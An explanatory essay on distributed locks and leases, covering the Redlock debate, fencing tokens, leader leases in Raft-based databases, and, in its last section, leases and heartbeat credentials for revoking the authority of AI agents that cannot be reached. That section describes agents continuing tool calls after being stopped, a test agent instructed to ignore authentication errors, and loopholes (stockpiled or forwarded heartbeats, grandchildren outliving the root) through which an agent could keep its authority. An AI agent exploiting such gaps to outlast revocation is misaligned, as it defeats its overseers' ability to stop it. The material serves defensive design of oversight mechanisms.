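Kleppmann's article was mainly a critique of Redlock, which Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, designed to make Redis locks more reliable. The simplest Redis lock is a key with an expiry time on one server. If that server fails, nobody can get a lock. Adding a replica doesn't solve this, because Redis copies data to replicas after a delay. If the main server gives A the lock and crashes before copying the key, the replica that takes over can give the same lock to B.

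Redlock uses several independent servers, usually five, with no copying between them. The documentation of Valkey, a database that split off from Redis, describes the procedure:

1. The client reads its clock.
2. It asks all five servers to create the same key, with the same random value and the same expiry time. A server agrees only if the key doesn't already exist. For a ten-second lock, the client gives each server perhaps 5 to 50 milliseconds to answer.
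3. It reads its clock again. It has the lock only if at least three servers agreed and the time that has passed is less than the lock's term.
4. The remaining time is the term minus the time that has passed, minus an allowance for clock drift.
5. If it didn't get the lock, it deletes the key from all five servers and tries again after a random delay.

With a ten-second term, 0.2 seconds to collect the answers and an allowance of 0.1 seconds, the client has 9.7 seconds left for its work.

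The random value keeps a client from deleting another client's lock. If A finishes after its lock has expired and B has taken over, a plain delete command would remove B's key. A therefore asks each server to delete the key only if it still has A's value.

A server that crashes may lose its record of A's lock. If it then grants the lock to B, B can reach a majority while A still holds one. To prevent this, a restarted server has to stay out of service for slightly longer than the longest lock term, as in Gray and Cheriton's design, or save every change to disk before it replies.

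### Kleppmann's objections

Kleppmann considered the lack of a fencing token enough reason by itself not to use Redlock where correctness depends on the lock. Redlock's random values are unique but have no order, so a store can't use them to determine which of two locks is newer. A counter kept on one Redis server to put them in order would be lost if that server failed, and counters on all five servers would get out of sync.

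Suppose each server raised its own counter at every grant and the client used the highest number it received as its token. A might lock servers 1, 2 and 3 and receive 40, 35 and 33, giving it token 40. Later B might lock servers 3, 4 and 5 and receive 34, 30 and 31, giving it token 34. The store would then refuse B, the rightful holder, because its token is lower than A's. Kleppmann thought that generating proper tokens would probably require a consensus algorithm.

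His other objections concern time. Redis measured expiry with a time-of-day clock, which can jump:

1. A locks servers 1, 2 and 3. A network fault keeps it from reaching 4 and 5.
2. The clock on server 3 jumps forward, and the key there expires early.
3. B locks servers 3, 4 and 5, and now both workers have a majority.

A pause could have the same effect even if all clocks are correct. Client A asks all five servers for the lock and freezes while their answers are on the way. The keys expire, and client B takes the lock on all five servers. Client A then resumes and reads the old answers, which grant it the lock.

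Kleppmann's recommendation depends on whether a lock is for efficiency or correctness, a distinction for which he cites Burrows's paper. If a failed lock only makes a program repeat a large computation, he recommends one Redis server rather than five, with a note in the code that the lock may occasionally fail. If a failed lock can corrupt data, he recommends a consensus system such as ZooKeeper, with fencing tokens on every access, because Redlock depends on too many assumptions about time.

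### Sanfilippo's answers on time

Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day, pointing out that Kleppmann's pause example omits the second clock reading. When A resumes and reads the old answers, it also reads its clock, finds that more than ten seconds have passed, and discards the lock. The same check catches any network delay while A is collecting answers.

Sanfilippo is right about that example. But A can also freeze just after the second reading, and Redlock has no protection against that. He acknowledged this and replied that every lock with an expiry time has the same weakness. He is right, which is a good reason to use fencing tokens with any such lock. The pause therefore doesn't show a fault specific to Redlock, since a ZooKeeper lock without tokens fails in the same way.

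Sanfilippo argued that Redlock only needs the machines' clocks to run at about the same rate, and that an error of 10% would be acceptable. Operators can prevent clock jumps by not setting clocks by hand and by configuring the time software to correct errors gradually. He agreed that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock and planned to make the change within weeks.

The 10% figure is safe only if the allowance for drift is large enough. The inequality H ≤ T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) requires a client with a ten-second lock and clocks that may be off by 10% to stop after about 8.2 seconds. Sanfilippo's later guide, *The Redlock Algorithm*, gives 1% to 2% as the typical allowance, which covers errors of only about 0.5% to 1% in each clock. If A has locked exactly three servers and one of them runs 10% fast, that server frees the key after 9.1 seconds. With a 1% allowance, A keeps using the lock until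 9.9 seconds, so A and B can both hold it for up to 0.8 seconds.

Ordinary computer clocks are far more accurate than that, so jumps are the more realistic danger. *til clock skew exists* (2016), a programmer's blog post written during the dispute, mentions acquaintances who had encountered clock skew in practice. Kleppmann has the stronger argument. If one server's clock jumps, a system that uses consensus to record who has the lock still doesn't give it to two clients at once. It might end A's lease too early, but its counter, which Redlock lacks, would still give B a higher token, so a store that checks tokens would stay safe.

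### Does a store that checks tokens need a lock?

Sanfilippo also questioned the use of a token. He argued that a store that accepts only increasing tokens is already linearizable, and that a program with such a store has another way to resolve conflicts. The program may then need no lock, or only a weak one to save effort.

Suppose the store numbers each version of the order file and accepts a write only if the version hasn't changed since the worker read it. If workers A and B both read version 7 and B writes first, the file becomes version 8. The store rejects A's write, and A reads the file again and retries. No order is lost even without a lock, which would only save A the wasted attempt.

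The argument is weaker for a leader that makes many changes over hours or days. A version check blocks an outdated write to one file, but an old leader could still read the current version of another file and change it. With a token, the old leader can't change anything in the store once the new leader has contacted the store. A lock also handles tasks the store would otherwise have to do, such as choosing one leader, detecting when it has gone and keeping the others waiting. The store then only has to keep a number and compare each request's token with it.

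The argument also gives little reason to use Redlock. If the store can check each write, a lock on one Redis server prevents nearly as much duplicate work as Redlock, although the lock is unavailable whenever that server is down. Without that check, Redlock doesn't protect the store from a paused client.

Sanfilippo proposed using Redlock's random values instead of increasing numbers. A worker writes its random value into the store as a mark before reading the file, and the store accepts the worker's later write only if that mark is still there. If A freezes after setting its mark, B replaces the mark with its own and the store later refuses A's write, which prevents lost orders.

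The random mark doesn't show which client got the lock later, however. Suppose A freezes after getting the lock but before setting its mark. B then gets the lock, sets its mark and reads the file. A resumes, replaces B's mark, reads the file and writes. No order disappears, but the store accepts A's write and refuses B's, even though A's lock has expired and B now holds it. With numbered tokens, the store would have refused A's mark because A's token, 33, is lower than B's, 34.

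Comparing random marks makes the same demands on the store as comparing numbers. The store has to compare the mark and write the file in one atomic step, and a replica that hasn't received B's mark would still accept A's. Sanfilippo therefore seems mistaken in considering random values more practical on the grounds that they don't require strong guarantees from the store.

His most practical objection is that many resources can't check a token. People use locks to coordinate the movement of physical objects or calls to another company's service, and he wrote that locks are most useful where there is no other control. Fencing tokens don't help in these cases, but neither Redlock nor ZooKeeper can make such uses fully safe. The owner can leave a long gap between lock holders, or design the action so that repeating it has no further effect, as when a payment service ignores a second request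 with the same payment number.

The need for a token therefore depends on what a failed lock would cost and what the resource can check:

| What the lock protects | Suitable protection |
|---|---|
| Work that may run twice without harm | A lock on one server, without a token |
| One file in a store that can check versions | The version check, with a lock only to save effort |
| Many changes by one leader in a store that can compare numbers | A lease, with a fencing token on every request |
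| A device or outside service that can't compare numbers | A lease with a generous gap between holders, and actions that are safe to repeat |

An error raised after a program loses its lock cannot replace a fencing token, because the program may already have changed the data by then. HackerNoon gives the example of a lock library for Amazon's DynamoDB, which raises such an error if a heartbeat detects the loss. HackerNoon therefore considers the library safe to use only for efficiency unless the user adds fencing.

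### What the documentation advises now

After Sanfilippo replied, Kleppmann added a note saying that the reply made some good points but that he stood by his conclusions. Later documentation has largely adopted his position on tokens. Valkey's documentation still presents Redlock as safer than a lock on one server, but it says "You should implement fencing tokens." It gives this advice for every distributed locking system and describes tokens as especially important for long-running work. It also warns that Valkey doesn't use a monotonic clock for expiry, so a clock shift can let two processes acquire the same lock. The page carries a notice that it needs technical review.

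Sanfilippo's own guide, *The Redlock Algorithm*, is now closer to Kleppmann's position too. Part of a collection of Redis patterns that he announced in 2026, it recommends using fencing tokens for critical applications and using systems such as etcd or ZooKeeper when absolute correctness is required. It acknowledges that Redlock's random values provide no ordering and that clock jumps can compromise safety. It still lists choosing a leader among copies of an application as a suitable use, which is reasonable only if two leaders can briefly be active at once without causing damage.

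Some software now supplies fencing tokens. Redisson's *Locks and synchronizers*, the documentation of a client library for Redis and Valkey, describes a "Fenced Lock" for guarding an outside resource against a client whose lock has expired, though the resource still has to check the token.

The advice on Redis's own pages is less consistent. The reference page for *SETNX*, an older locking command, recommends Redlock instead because it "offers better guarantees". A Redis overview of locking describes Redlock as aiming for strong consistency and protection against most failures, and doesn't mention fencing tokens.

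## How do replicated databases use leases to answer reads?

A fencing token protects the order file because every write goes through a store that can reject it. Replicated databases use the same idea internally. They keep copies of the data on several servers, one of which is the leader. Each new leader gets a higher number, so the other servers can reject writes from an old one. Reads are harder to protect because a leader can answer them from its own copy without contacting any server that could reject the request.

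### Why an old leader can read but not write

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a consensus protocol. MongoDB, CockroachDB and etcd all use versions of it. A Raft leader adds each write to a numbered list, the log, and sends it to the other servers, called followers. Once a majority of servers have stored the write, the leader commits it and confirms it to the client. Each election begins a new epoch with a higher number, called a term. These terms are unrelated to the lease term, which is the time a lease lasts.

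Suppose five servers each hold a copy of the order file, which contains 100 orders. A partition cuts off the leader, whose term number is 7, and one follower from the other three servers. Those three elect a new leader with term number 8, and worker B adds an order through it. The old leader hasn't learned of the election, and worker A can still reach the old leader.

- If A sends it a write, the old leader can store the write on only two servers, so it can't commit it. If a message does get through to one of the other three, that server refuses it because 7 is lower than 8.
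- If A asks for the file, the old leader can read its own copy and return 100 orders, although the database has already confirmed B's order.

For writes, the term number is a fencing token that the followers check. Paxos uses sequence numbers in the same way. *Paxos Made Live* (Chandra, Griesemer and Redstone, 2007) explains that a replica that wants to lead picks a higher number than any it has seen, and the replicas that accept it promise to reject messages from earlier leaders. Chubby, whose database the paper describes, also makes every database operation conditional on an epoch number. A request therefore fails if the master lost its position while handling the request, even if the master has since regained it.

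A server answering a local read doesn't check with other servers, so the read's safety depends on timing. *LeaseGuard* cites a proof by Katsarakis and colleagues that no linearizable read can be purely local in an asynchronous system that tolerates even one crash. A database must therefore either contact other servers for each read or make an assumption about clocks.

The problem is rare for any one group of servers but common across a large service. MongoDB's public cloud runs about 200,000 Raft groups, and about half of them hold an election in any week. Half of those elections are unplanned.

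### The cost of asking a majority

A database can avoid relying on clocks by putting each read through the log as if it were a write. MongoDB does something close to this when a user requests a consistent read. The leader writes an empty log entry and waits for a majority to store it. Raft's own method takes less work, because the leader only exchanges heartbeats with a majority before answering a read, to confirm that no other server has replaced it.

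Both methods add at least one network round trip to every read in case an election has happened, though one almost never has. Reads make up most of the work in many databases. *Towards Reconfigurable Linearizable Reads* (Thiessen, Khazma and colleagues, 2024) cites a Google advertising system in which reads outnumbered writes by about a thousand to one.

### How a leader lease works

With a leader lease, the other servers promise not to accept a new leader for a limited time. In Chubby, this master lease is separate from the session leases that clients hold:

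1. Each replica implicitly grants a lease to the master that led the previous round of Paxos.
2. While the lease lasts, the replica refuses to process Paxos messages from any other would-be master.
3. The master counts a shorter time than the replicas do, to allow for clock drift.
4. The master regularly submits a dummy value to Paxos, which renews the lease.

While the master holds its lease, no other replica can change the data, because doing so takes a majority and any majority includes at least one replica that has promised to refuse. The master's copy is therefore up to date, and the master can answer reads without consulting the other replicas. Chandra and colleagues report that Chubby's masters kept their leases for several days at a time.

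Ongaro later sketched a similar lease for Raft. It relies on followers refusing to vote for a new leader if they have heard from the current one within a set time, the election timeout. The leader notes the time, sends heartbeats, and may answer reads under the lease once a majority has replied. As described for TiKV, a distributed data store, the lease starts at the noted time and lasts for the election timeout divided by a bound on clock drift. With a ten-second timeout and a bound of 1.01, it lasts about 9.9 seconds.

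*Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?* gives the same rule but multiplies by the drift figure, which is safe only if that figure is less than 1. *LeaseGuard* lists more serious implementation bugs in two widely used Raft libraries, HashiCorp's and etcd's, that could let a leader return old data. Users reported these bugs in 2016 and 2024, and they were still open when the paper appeared in December 2025.

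Leader leases also make the database wait after a leader fails, because the followers must honor the lease until it expires, even if the leader is dead. In one component of the database TiDB, this causes a ten-second outage after an election. Requests pile up during the outage and can overwhelm the new leader when it starts work. A leader whose disk fails while its heartbeats continue can be worse than a dead one, because it keeps renewing its lease but can't carry out any writes.

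### LeaseGuard uses the log as the lease

LeaseGuard, designed by researchers at MongoDB, needs no separate lease messages. Every log entry records when the leader created it, and a committed entry serves as a lease for a period Δ after its creation. Ordinary writes renew the lease, and a leader with no writes to make can renew it by adding an empty entry. A leader that can't write to the log loses its lease, so a leader with a broken disk can no longer remain leader by renewing its lease.

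LeaseGuard relies on Raft electing only servers whose logs contain every committed entry, so a new leader already has a record of the old leader's lease. Paxos doesn't guarantee that a new leader has every committed entry, so LeaseGuard can't be used with it unchanged.

LeaseGuard lets the followers elect a new leader before the old lease ends, but restricts what each leader may do:

- A leader may answer a read from its own copy only if its newest committed entry is less than Δ old.
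- A new leader may not commit anything until every entry from earlier leaders in its log is more than Δ old.

Suppose Δ is ten seconds. The old leader creates entries 48 to 51 at second 0 and then loses contact with most of the group. The new leader wins its election at second 3. It has all four entries but knows only that entry 48 was committed.

| Seconds | Old leader | New leader |
|---|---|---|
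| 0 to 3 | Answers reads, can't commit writes | Not yet elected |
| 3 to 10 | Answers reads, can't commit writes | Answers reads that entries 49 to 51 don't affect; stores and copies new writes without confirming them |
| After 10 | Refuses reads | Commits the waiting writes and answers all reads |

The paper calls entries 49 to 51 the limbo region. The old leader may have committed some of them before it lost contact. If the new leader ignored them, it could miss a write that a client already knows has succeeded. If it applied them all, it could return newer data than the old leader is still returning, and a client that read from both could see a change appear and then vanish. So the new leader refuses reads that depend on these entries.

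The new leader can start copying new writes to the other replicas before second 10. Once a majority has stored these writes, they will survive a crash of the new leader, and the new leader can commit them all together when the old lease ends. For planned maintenance, the outgoing leader can commit a final entry that gives up its lease, so its successor doesn't have to wait.

The correctness proof has to show that once a leader has committed a write, every later read takes account of it. There are three places the read could go:

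- **The leader that committed the write.** It has already applied the write to its own copy.
- **A leader with a lower term number.** Its last committed entry is also in the log of the leader that committed the write, which had to wait until that entry was more than Δ old. The old leader's lease has therefore ended, and it refuses the read.
- **A leader with a higher term number.** Its log contains the write. If it knows that the write was committed, it applies the write before reading. If not, the write is in its limbo region, and it refuses any read that the write affects.

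The designers also checked LeaseGuard with a formal model, but their first model did not reveal the limbo problem. It combined several steps into one, which left out the moment when the error could occur.

### What LeaseGuard gains

The researchers added LeaseGuard to LogCabin, the reference implementation of Raft, and ran it on three Amazon servers placed close together. LogCabin handled about 1,000 writes a second when the leader checked with a majority for each read, and about 10,000 with LeaseGuard, because reads no longer competed with writes for the network and disks. Reads were just as fast with Ongaro's simpler lease, so LeaseGuard's main advantage over other leases is what happens after a leader fails.

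In a test of this, the leader crashed while a client was sending 30,000 requests a second, a third of them writes. The lease lasted one second and the election timeout was half a second, so the new leader had to wait about half a second for the old lease to end. Of the 10,000 reads the client attempted in that time, 9,930 succeeded. The other 70 failed because they depended on the 37 entries in the limbo region. With an ordinary lease, all 10,000 would have failed.

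The test conditions favour LeaseGuard. The paper recommends making the lease as long as the election timeout if that timeout is fixed. The old lease then ends at about the time the new leader takes over, so there is little waiting to avoid. The client also spread its requests fairly evenly, with only 1.6% going to the most popular item. In a simulation with 100 entries in limbo, the new leader had to refuse more reads as requests became concentrated on a few items.

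### Letting other servers answer

With a leader lease, only the leader can answer alone, so a user in Europe whose leader is in America waits for an ocean crossing on every read. Thiessen and colleagues treat the choice of who may answer as a choice of two sets of servers, those that a read contacts and those that a write must reach before the leader confirms it. Any set that a read may use must share at least one server with any set that a write may use. For five servers, this gives the following options:

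| A read contacts | A write must reach |
|---|---|
| The leader | Any three, including the leader |
| Any one server | All five |
| Any two servers | Any four |
| Any three servers | Any three |

Panas points out that reading from any three servers needs neither leases nor assumptions about clocks. The faster ways to read need leases, either to keep an old leader from answering or to let writes continue when a server they must reach has failed.

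Bodega lets the operator choose which servers, called responders, may answer reads for each item of data. A list called the roster names the leader and the responders. Every server grants leases to every other, promising to keep to the current roster. A responder may answer a read alone only while it holds leases from a majority, counting itself, and has caught up with earlier writes. The leader confirms a write to an item only when a majority of servers and all of that item's responders have stored it. If a read arrives while a write is in progress, the responder delays the read until it learns that the write will be committed, instead of sending the client to the leader.

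*Bodega* reports that, on a cluster spread over five sites with a moderate number of writes, reads were on average 5.6 to 13.1 times as fast as with earlier methods. However, writes depend on every responder. When the researchers crashed one, *Bodega*'s servers took about 1.1 seconds to react, then waited another 2.6 seconds for the leases to expire before writes could resume. A planned change of roster took only about 75 milliseconds, because live servers can give up their leases immediately.

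Ditto, which Panas published in October 2026, can change which servers a read contacts while the database is running. It keeps the current choice in a second replicated log that every server can read locally under a lease. After a change, a server gets the number of the latest write from the leader and never returns data older than that write. Otherwise, a read might go to a server that earlier writes had been allowed to skip.

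Larger read sets help when one server is slow but hasn't failed. If any two servers together can answer a read, a write needs to reach only four of the five and can skip the slow one. In a test with delays copied from five Amazon regions, Panas slowed one server by 600 milliseconds. Writes took 222 milliseconds after Ditto switched to sets of two, compared with 640 for a fixed arrangement in which four servers could each answer reads alone. Reads were slightly slower, at 222 milliseconds against 188. Panas had programmed in advance when Ditto would switch, so the test doesn't show whether Ditto could choose that moment well by itself.

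### What a wrong clock would do

Most of LeaseGuard needs only timers with bounded drift, but letting a new leader answer reads under the old leader's lease requires more than that. Suppose a second leader replaces the first, and then a third replaces the second without the second knowing. If the second and third had each timed the first leader's lease from when they copied the last entry, they could disagree about when it ended. The third could then start committing writes while the second was still answering reads.

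LeaseGuard uses clocks that report a range of times guaranteed to include the true one. A server treats an entry as more than Δ old only if the earliest possible current time is more than Δ after the latest time the leader could have created the entry. Amazon has offered suitable clocks since 2023, and the clocks in the LogCabin tests were accurate to within 50 microseconds.

| Design | Clock assumption | What could happen if it failed |
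|---|---|---|
| Chubby's master lease and Ongaro's Raft lease | Bounded drift between the leader and the other servers | An old leader answers after a new one has committed writes |
| LeaseGuard | Correct error ranges for reads under an inherited lease, bounded drift for the rest | An old leader answers after a newer one has committed writes |
| Bodega | Bounded drift between every pair of servers | A server that is no longer a responder answers without the latest writes |
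| Ditto | Bounded drift, or clocks that agree to within a known limit | A server uses an outdated read set, or leaves out a write that the leader has confirmed |

Ditto could return old data if a server's clock ran too slowly, even if no server had failed and nobody had changed the read sets. To shorten delays, its leader gives each write an earliest confirmation time, and until then the other servers can safely leave the write out of their answers. A server with a slow clock would keep leaving the write out after the leader had confirmed it.

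In each case, worker A would receive a reply with 100 orders and no error message. The term number would still keep an old leader from committing writes, but it wouldn't stop A from using the old data. If A then added its own order to the 100 and wrote the file back through the new leader, the write would carry the current term number, and B's order would be lost unless the database also checked the file's version.

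## Can a lease end the authority of an AI agent that nobody can reach?

Suppose worker A is now an AI agent. Another agent started it, gave it permission to change the order file, and then lost contact with it. A lease can still end A's permission within a known time, without any message reaching A, as long as the store refuses A's requests after the lease expires.

So far, a lease has mostly served to pass a right from A to B. Here A's right may have to end without a successor, so a fencing token isn't enough and the store must also check the time. The guarantee then no longer depends on A obeying its own deadline.

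### From locks to permissions

| Part of the lease | For a lock | For an AI agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | The lock service | The principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for), or a parent agent that delegates work |
| Holder | Worker A | The agent |
| Leased right | Use of the order file | Permission to call certain services, for example to change code |
| Protected resource | The store | Every service that can carry out the agent's calls |

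Operators have other ways to stop an agent, but many of them depend on the software that runs it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found none in which pausing, cancelling or timing out a run reliably prevented further actions. Ending the agent's process may not be enough either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that the agent may already have started tasks elsewhere or passed credentials to other agents, which outlive the process.

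An access token with an expiry time is a simple lease. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting programs act on a user's behalf, a server issues a token, the program presents it with each request, and services refuse it after it expires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) notes that GitHub gives automated apps tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories.

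An agent that makes several calls a second can do a lot in an hour. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent keep a few permissions permanently and lease the rest, with shorter terms for more powerful ones. In their example, the agent may read a repository for up to 60 minutes and write to it for up to 20. When a lease expires, the issuer withdraws the permission without the agent's cooperation. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the issuer to reach a service.

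Agents also delegate to other agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to make them expire. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, found no clear way to pass a revocation down a chain of tokens that agents had delegated offline. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) takes the simple precaution of not letting a sub-agent's permission outlast its parent's. The whole chain then ends by the time the first agent's permission expires, but with one-hour tokens that can still take up to an hour.

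### A heartbeat from the parent

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, May 2026) describes a design that shortens the wait by making a child agent's authority depend on regular signs of life from its parent. The design relies on digital signatures, which only the owner of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

1. The parent gives each child a signing key and a credential. The credential contains a fingerprint of the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's name, so the child can't use another parent's heartbeats.
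2. The parent divides time into numbered intervals of length Δh. In each interval it signs a heartbeat containing the interval's number and sends the same heartbeat to all its children.
3. When a child calls a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with a recent heartbeat and returns the result with its credential.
4. The service works out the current interval from its own clock. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than W_max/Δh intervals old, or if the fingerprint or either signature is wrong.

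The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it doesn't have to contact the parent or a central server. If the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop, and services soon refuse the children, wherever they are running.

In Chubby, a client loses its session if it stops sending heartbeats. In this scheme, the parent sends the heartbeats, and the child loses its authority when they stop, even if the child is still working properly. Any service can also check a signed heartbeat itself, whereas Chubby relies on its master to track which clients have live sessions.

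Unlike a Chubby lock, a heartbeat doesn't give anyone exclusive use of a resource, because any number of children can use the same one. A parent that wants to move the order file from agent A to agent B still has to either wait until A's authority has ended or give both agents fencing tokens.

### Why the limit is 40 seconds

The longest time a child can keep its authority after the parent stops follows in four steps, if W_max is a whole number of intervals:

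1. The parent signs its last heartbeat in interval n, which began at time nΔh. It therefore stops no earlier than nΔh.
2. The service accepts that heartbeat until interval n + W_max/Δh is over.
3. By the service's clock, this happens at nΔh + W_max + Δh.
4. If the service's clock is behind the parent's by at most ε, it reaches that reading at most ε seconds late.

The child's authority therefore ends no later than

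W_max + Δh + ε

after the parent stops. Deochake recommends ten-second intervals and uses a W_max of 30 seconds, which gives 40 seconds plus clock error. A child with the newest heartbeat keeps its authority for 30 to 40 seconds, depending on when in the interval the parent stops. The time an operator takes to notice a problem comes on top of this, and a service may still finish work that it accepted earlier.

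The interval number comes from the time of day, so the two clocks have to show nearly the same time. This is stricter than the condition for a lease counted in seconds from a request, which needs only bounded clock drift.

The heartbeat interval involves the same trade-off as the lease term in a file cache. Each heartbeat is 168 bytes, so a parent with 1,000 children sends about 17 kilobytes a second at ten-second intervals. At two-second intervals it sends 84 kilobytes a second, but with a W_max of six seconds, the limit falls to eight seconds.

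### What happened when the parent died

With ten-second intervals, the longest time Deochake measured was 39.2 seconds, against a limit of 40. With two-second intervals, it was 7.8 seconds against a limit of 8.

Deochake also tested the design on five agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to work on files, databases and code in a sandbox. After Deochake killed the parent, the agents made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more, within the test's 20-second limit. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for almost an hour.

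In both cases the agents made about four calls a second, so the heartbeats shortened how long they kept making calls without slowing them down. The figure of 175 depends only on when the measurement ended. At the same rate, the tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls.

Deochake's claim of a 90-fold improvement also depends on the baseline, because it compares 40 seconds with an hour. Against a five-minute certificate, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. A signed token that lasted 40 seconds would expire just as soon, and a service could check it without contacting anyone. But the issuer would have to keep sending every child a new token, while the parent signs one heartbeat for all of them. The main gain is therefore that very short leases take little work to renew.

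Another test shows why the service should make the check. Deochake gave an agent a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. When the only defence was in the agent's own software, the agent made 20 calls after its authority was withdrawn. With heartbeats, it attempted ten calls after the limit had passed, and all of them failed.

### Lost heartbeats stop healthy agents

A service can't tell whether a parent has stopped or its heartbeats were lost, so it refuses the child's requests in both cases. To find out how often this would stop healthy agents, Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 ten-second intervals. When the network lost 10% of the heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests.

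Deochake says the rate is low because a child has to miss four heartbeats in a row. The probability of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, a fifteenth of the simulated rate. The simulation also produced refusals at loss rates of 1% and 5%, although no child missed four in a row in those runs.

The likely explanation is that the simulated children started without a heartbeat. If the network loses each heartbeat with probability p, a new child has none in the first interval with probability p, still none in the second with probability p², and none in the third with probability p³. From then on, the probability of a refusal is p⁴ in each interval. With one request per interval, the average over 100 intervals is

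(p + p² + p³ + 97p⁴) / 100

| Heartbeats lost | p⁴ alone | Expected if children start with none | Deochake's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.0006% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.16% | 0.40% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 0.81% | 1.20% | 1.24% |

The formula fits the simulation closely, so at 10% loss most of the refused children had probably not yet received their first heartbeat. A parent could avoid this by sending the first heartbeat with the credential.

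In practice, however, heartbeat losses are rarely independent. If the parent loses its connection, all its children stop receiving heartbeats at once, and Deochake acknowledges that a healthy group of agents then freezes after about 40 seconds. Sending heartbeats by extra routes helps if they reach every child. In a simulation where each agent forwarded heartbeats to three random others, about 11% of the agents never received any. When each agent forwarded them to five others, every agent received them.

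### What can extend an agent's authority

If the service's clock is 30 seconds behind, the limit rises from 40 to 70 seconds, and Deochake measured this increase. A clock that is ahead makes the service refuse healthy children too early, which is inconvenient but safe.

The service must also refuse heartbeats dated in the future. Deochake's tests did so, but the published pseudocode rejects only old ones. A parent can ask its children to shut down by sending a heartbeat with a special interval number, 2⁶⁴ − 1. Under ordinary arithmetic, the pseudocode would never treat that number as too old, so a child that ignored the request could use the heartbeat to keep its authority indefinitely.

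Where clocks are unreliable, Deochake suggests numbering heartbeats instead. The service accepts a heartbeat only if its number exceeds the last accepted number by no more than a set amount. Under that rule alone, a child could save an unused heartbeat and present it hours after the parent had stopped.

A parent can sign heartbeats for future intervals so that its children can keep working through a planned disconnection. A child with three ten-second intervals issued in advance can continue for up to 70 seconds after the parent stops, and one with an hour's worth can continue for more than an hour. Deochake advises limiting the supply to a small multiple of W_max. To cancel these heartbeats early, the operator has to tell every service to reject the parent's key, which requires a network connection that the design otherwise doesn't need.

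A thief with the parent's heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats until the services learn to reject that key. Deochake therefore assumes that the parent keeps it in secure hardware. The design derives the heartbeat key from the parent's identity key, so the identity key needs the same protection. Stealing a child's key does less harm, because the thief also needs fresh heartbeats. In a test, the thief and the real child both lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped.

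To end one child's authority, the parent stops sending that child heartbeats. But all its children use the same heartbeats, so the excluded child can continue if a sibling forwards them, and Deochake proposes forwarding between agents as one delivery method. The parent could prevent this by naming the intended child in each heartbeat, but it would then have to sign a separate heartbeat for every child.

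### Does stopping the parent stop the grandchildren?

Suppose a root agent starts agent M, and M starts agent G. The operator kills the root, but M keeps running and sending heartbeats to G. Services soon refuse M's own requests. But under the published pseudocode, a service that receives a request from G checks only M's heartbeat, so G can continue as long as M keeps sending heartbeats.

M could stop sending when its own authority ends. Each level would then add its own delay, so G could continue for up to 80 seconds and G's children for up to 120. The guarantee would also depend on M's cooperation again.

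The service would be safer if it required a fresh heartbeat from every ancestor. All the descendants would then lose their authority within 40 seconds of the root stopping, plus clock error, but the service would have to check more signatures. Deochake writes that the number of signatures grows in proportion to the depth of the hierarchy, which fits this stricter check better than it fits the pseudocode.

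In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all 48 below the root lost access within 16 seconds, and the lowest level kept access no longer than the others. A check of every ancestor would produce this result, but so would every parent stopping sending at once, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent in the middle keeps sending. In a smaller test with three levels, the grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit.

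*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that records each agent's full ancestry in a central ledger. Once an operator revokes an agent, the system refuses actions by all descendants that depend on that agent's authority, including any that were offline when it was revoked. The check needs current information from the ledger, so a service that can't reach the ledger has to refuse every agent.

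### Counting actions instead of seconds

An agent that makes four calls a second can make about 160 calls within a 40-second limit, while one ten times as fast could make about 1,600. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes time limits as poorly suited to fast agents and suggests limiting the number of operations as well.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a formal model of such a lease. The lease specifies a goal, a phase of the task, the resources and types of action allowed, and a number τ. It remains fresh as long as nobody has revoked or suspended it and the agent has carried out fewer than τ protected actions under it. If τ is 50, the agent can carry out up to 50 protected actions, whether over a second or a week.

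A limit on the number of actions doesn't depend on a clock, but it sets no date by which the authority must end. An unreachable agent that has used ten of its 50 actions could use the other 40 a year later. The lease of an agent that nobody can reach therefore needs a deadline too. Zhang and Zhang note that a lease can have both a count and a deadline, and end when either is reached.

A count is also harder to check offline. If two services keep separate counts, an agent allowed 50 actions in total can take 50 at each. Zhang and Zhang therefore assume a monitor that sees every protected action. The grantor could instead allow 25 actions at each service, but the agent might then run out at one while it still had some left at the other.

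Delegation can also multiply the total. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a child's count can't exceed its parent's, but nothing adds up the siblings' counts, so ten children of a parent with 50 actions could take 500. In a similar example from Zhu and Wang, an agent that may spend 100 units creates two successors, each with the same limit, and together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang's ledger prevents this by dividing the remaining budget among the successors in the same step that retires the original agent.

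A lease can expire after a set number of seconds or actions, but neither limit measures whether the agent still needs its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should trigger revocation, including the end or cancellation of the task and a change to the agent's prompt or model. If nobody acts on such an event, the lease still limits how long the agent keeps its authority.

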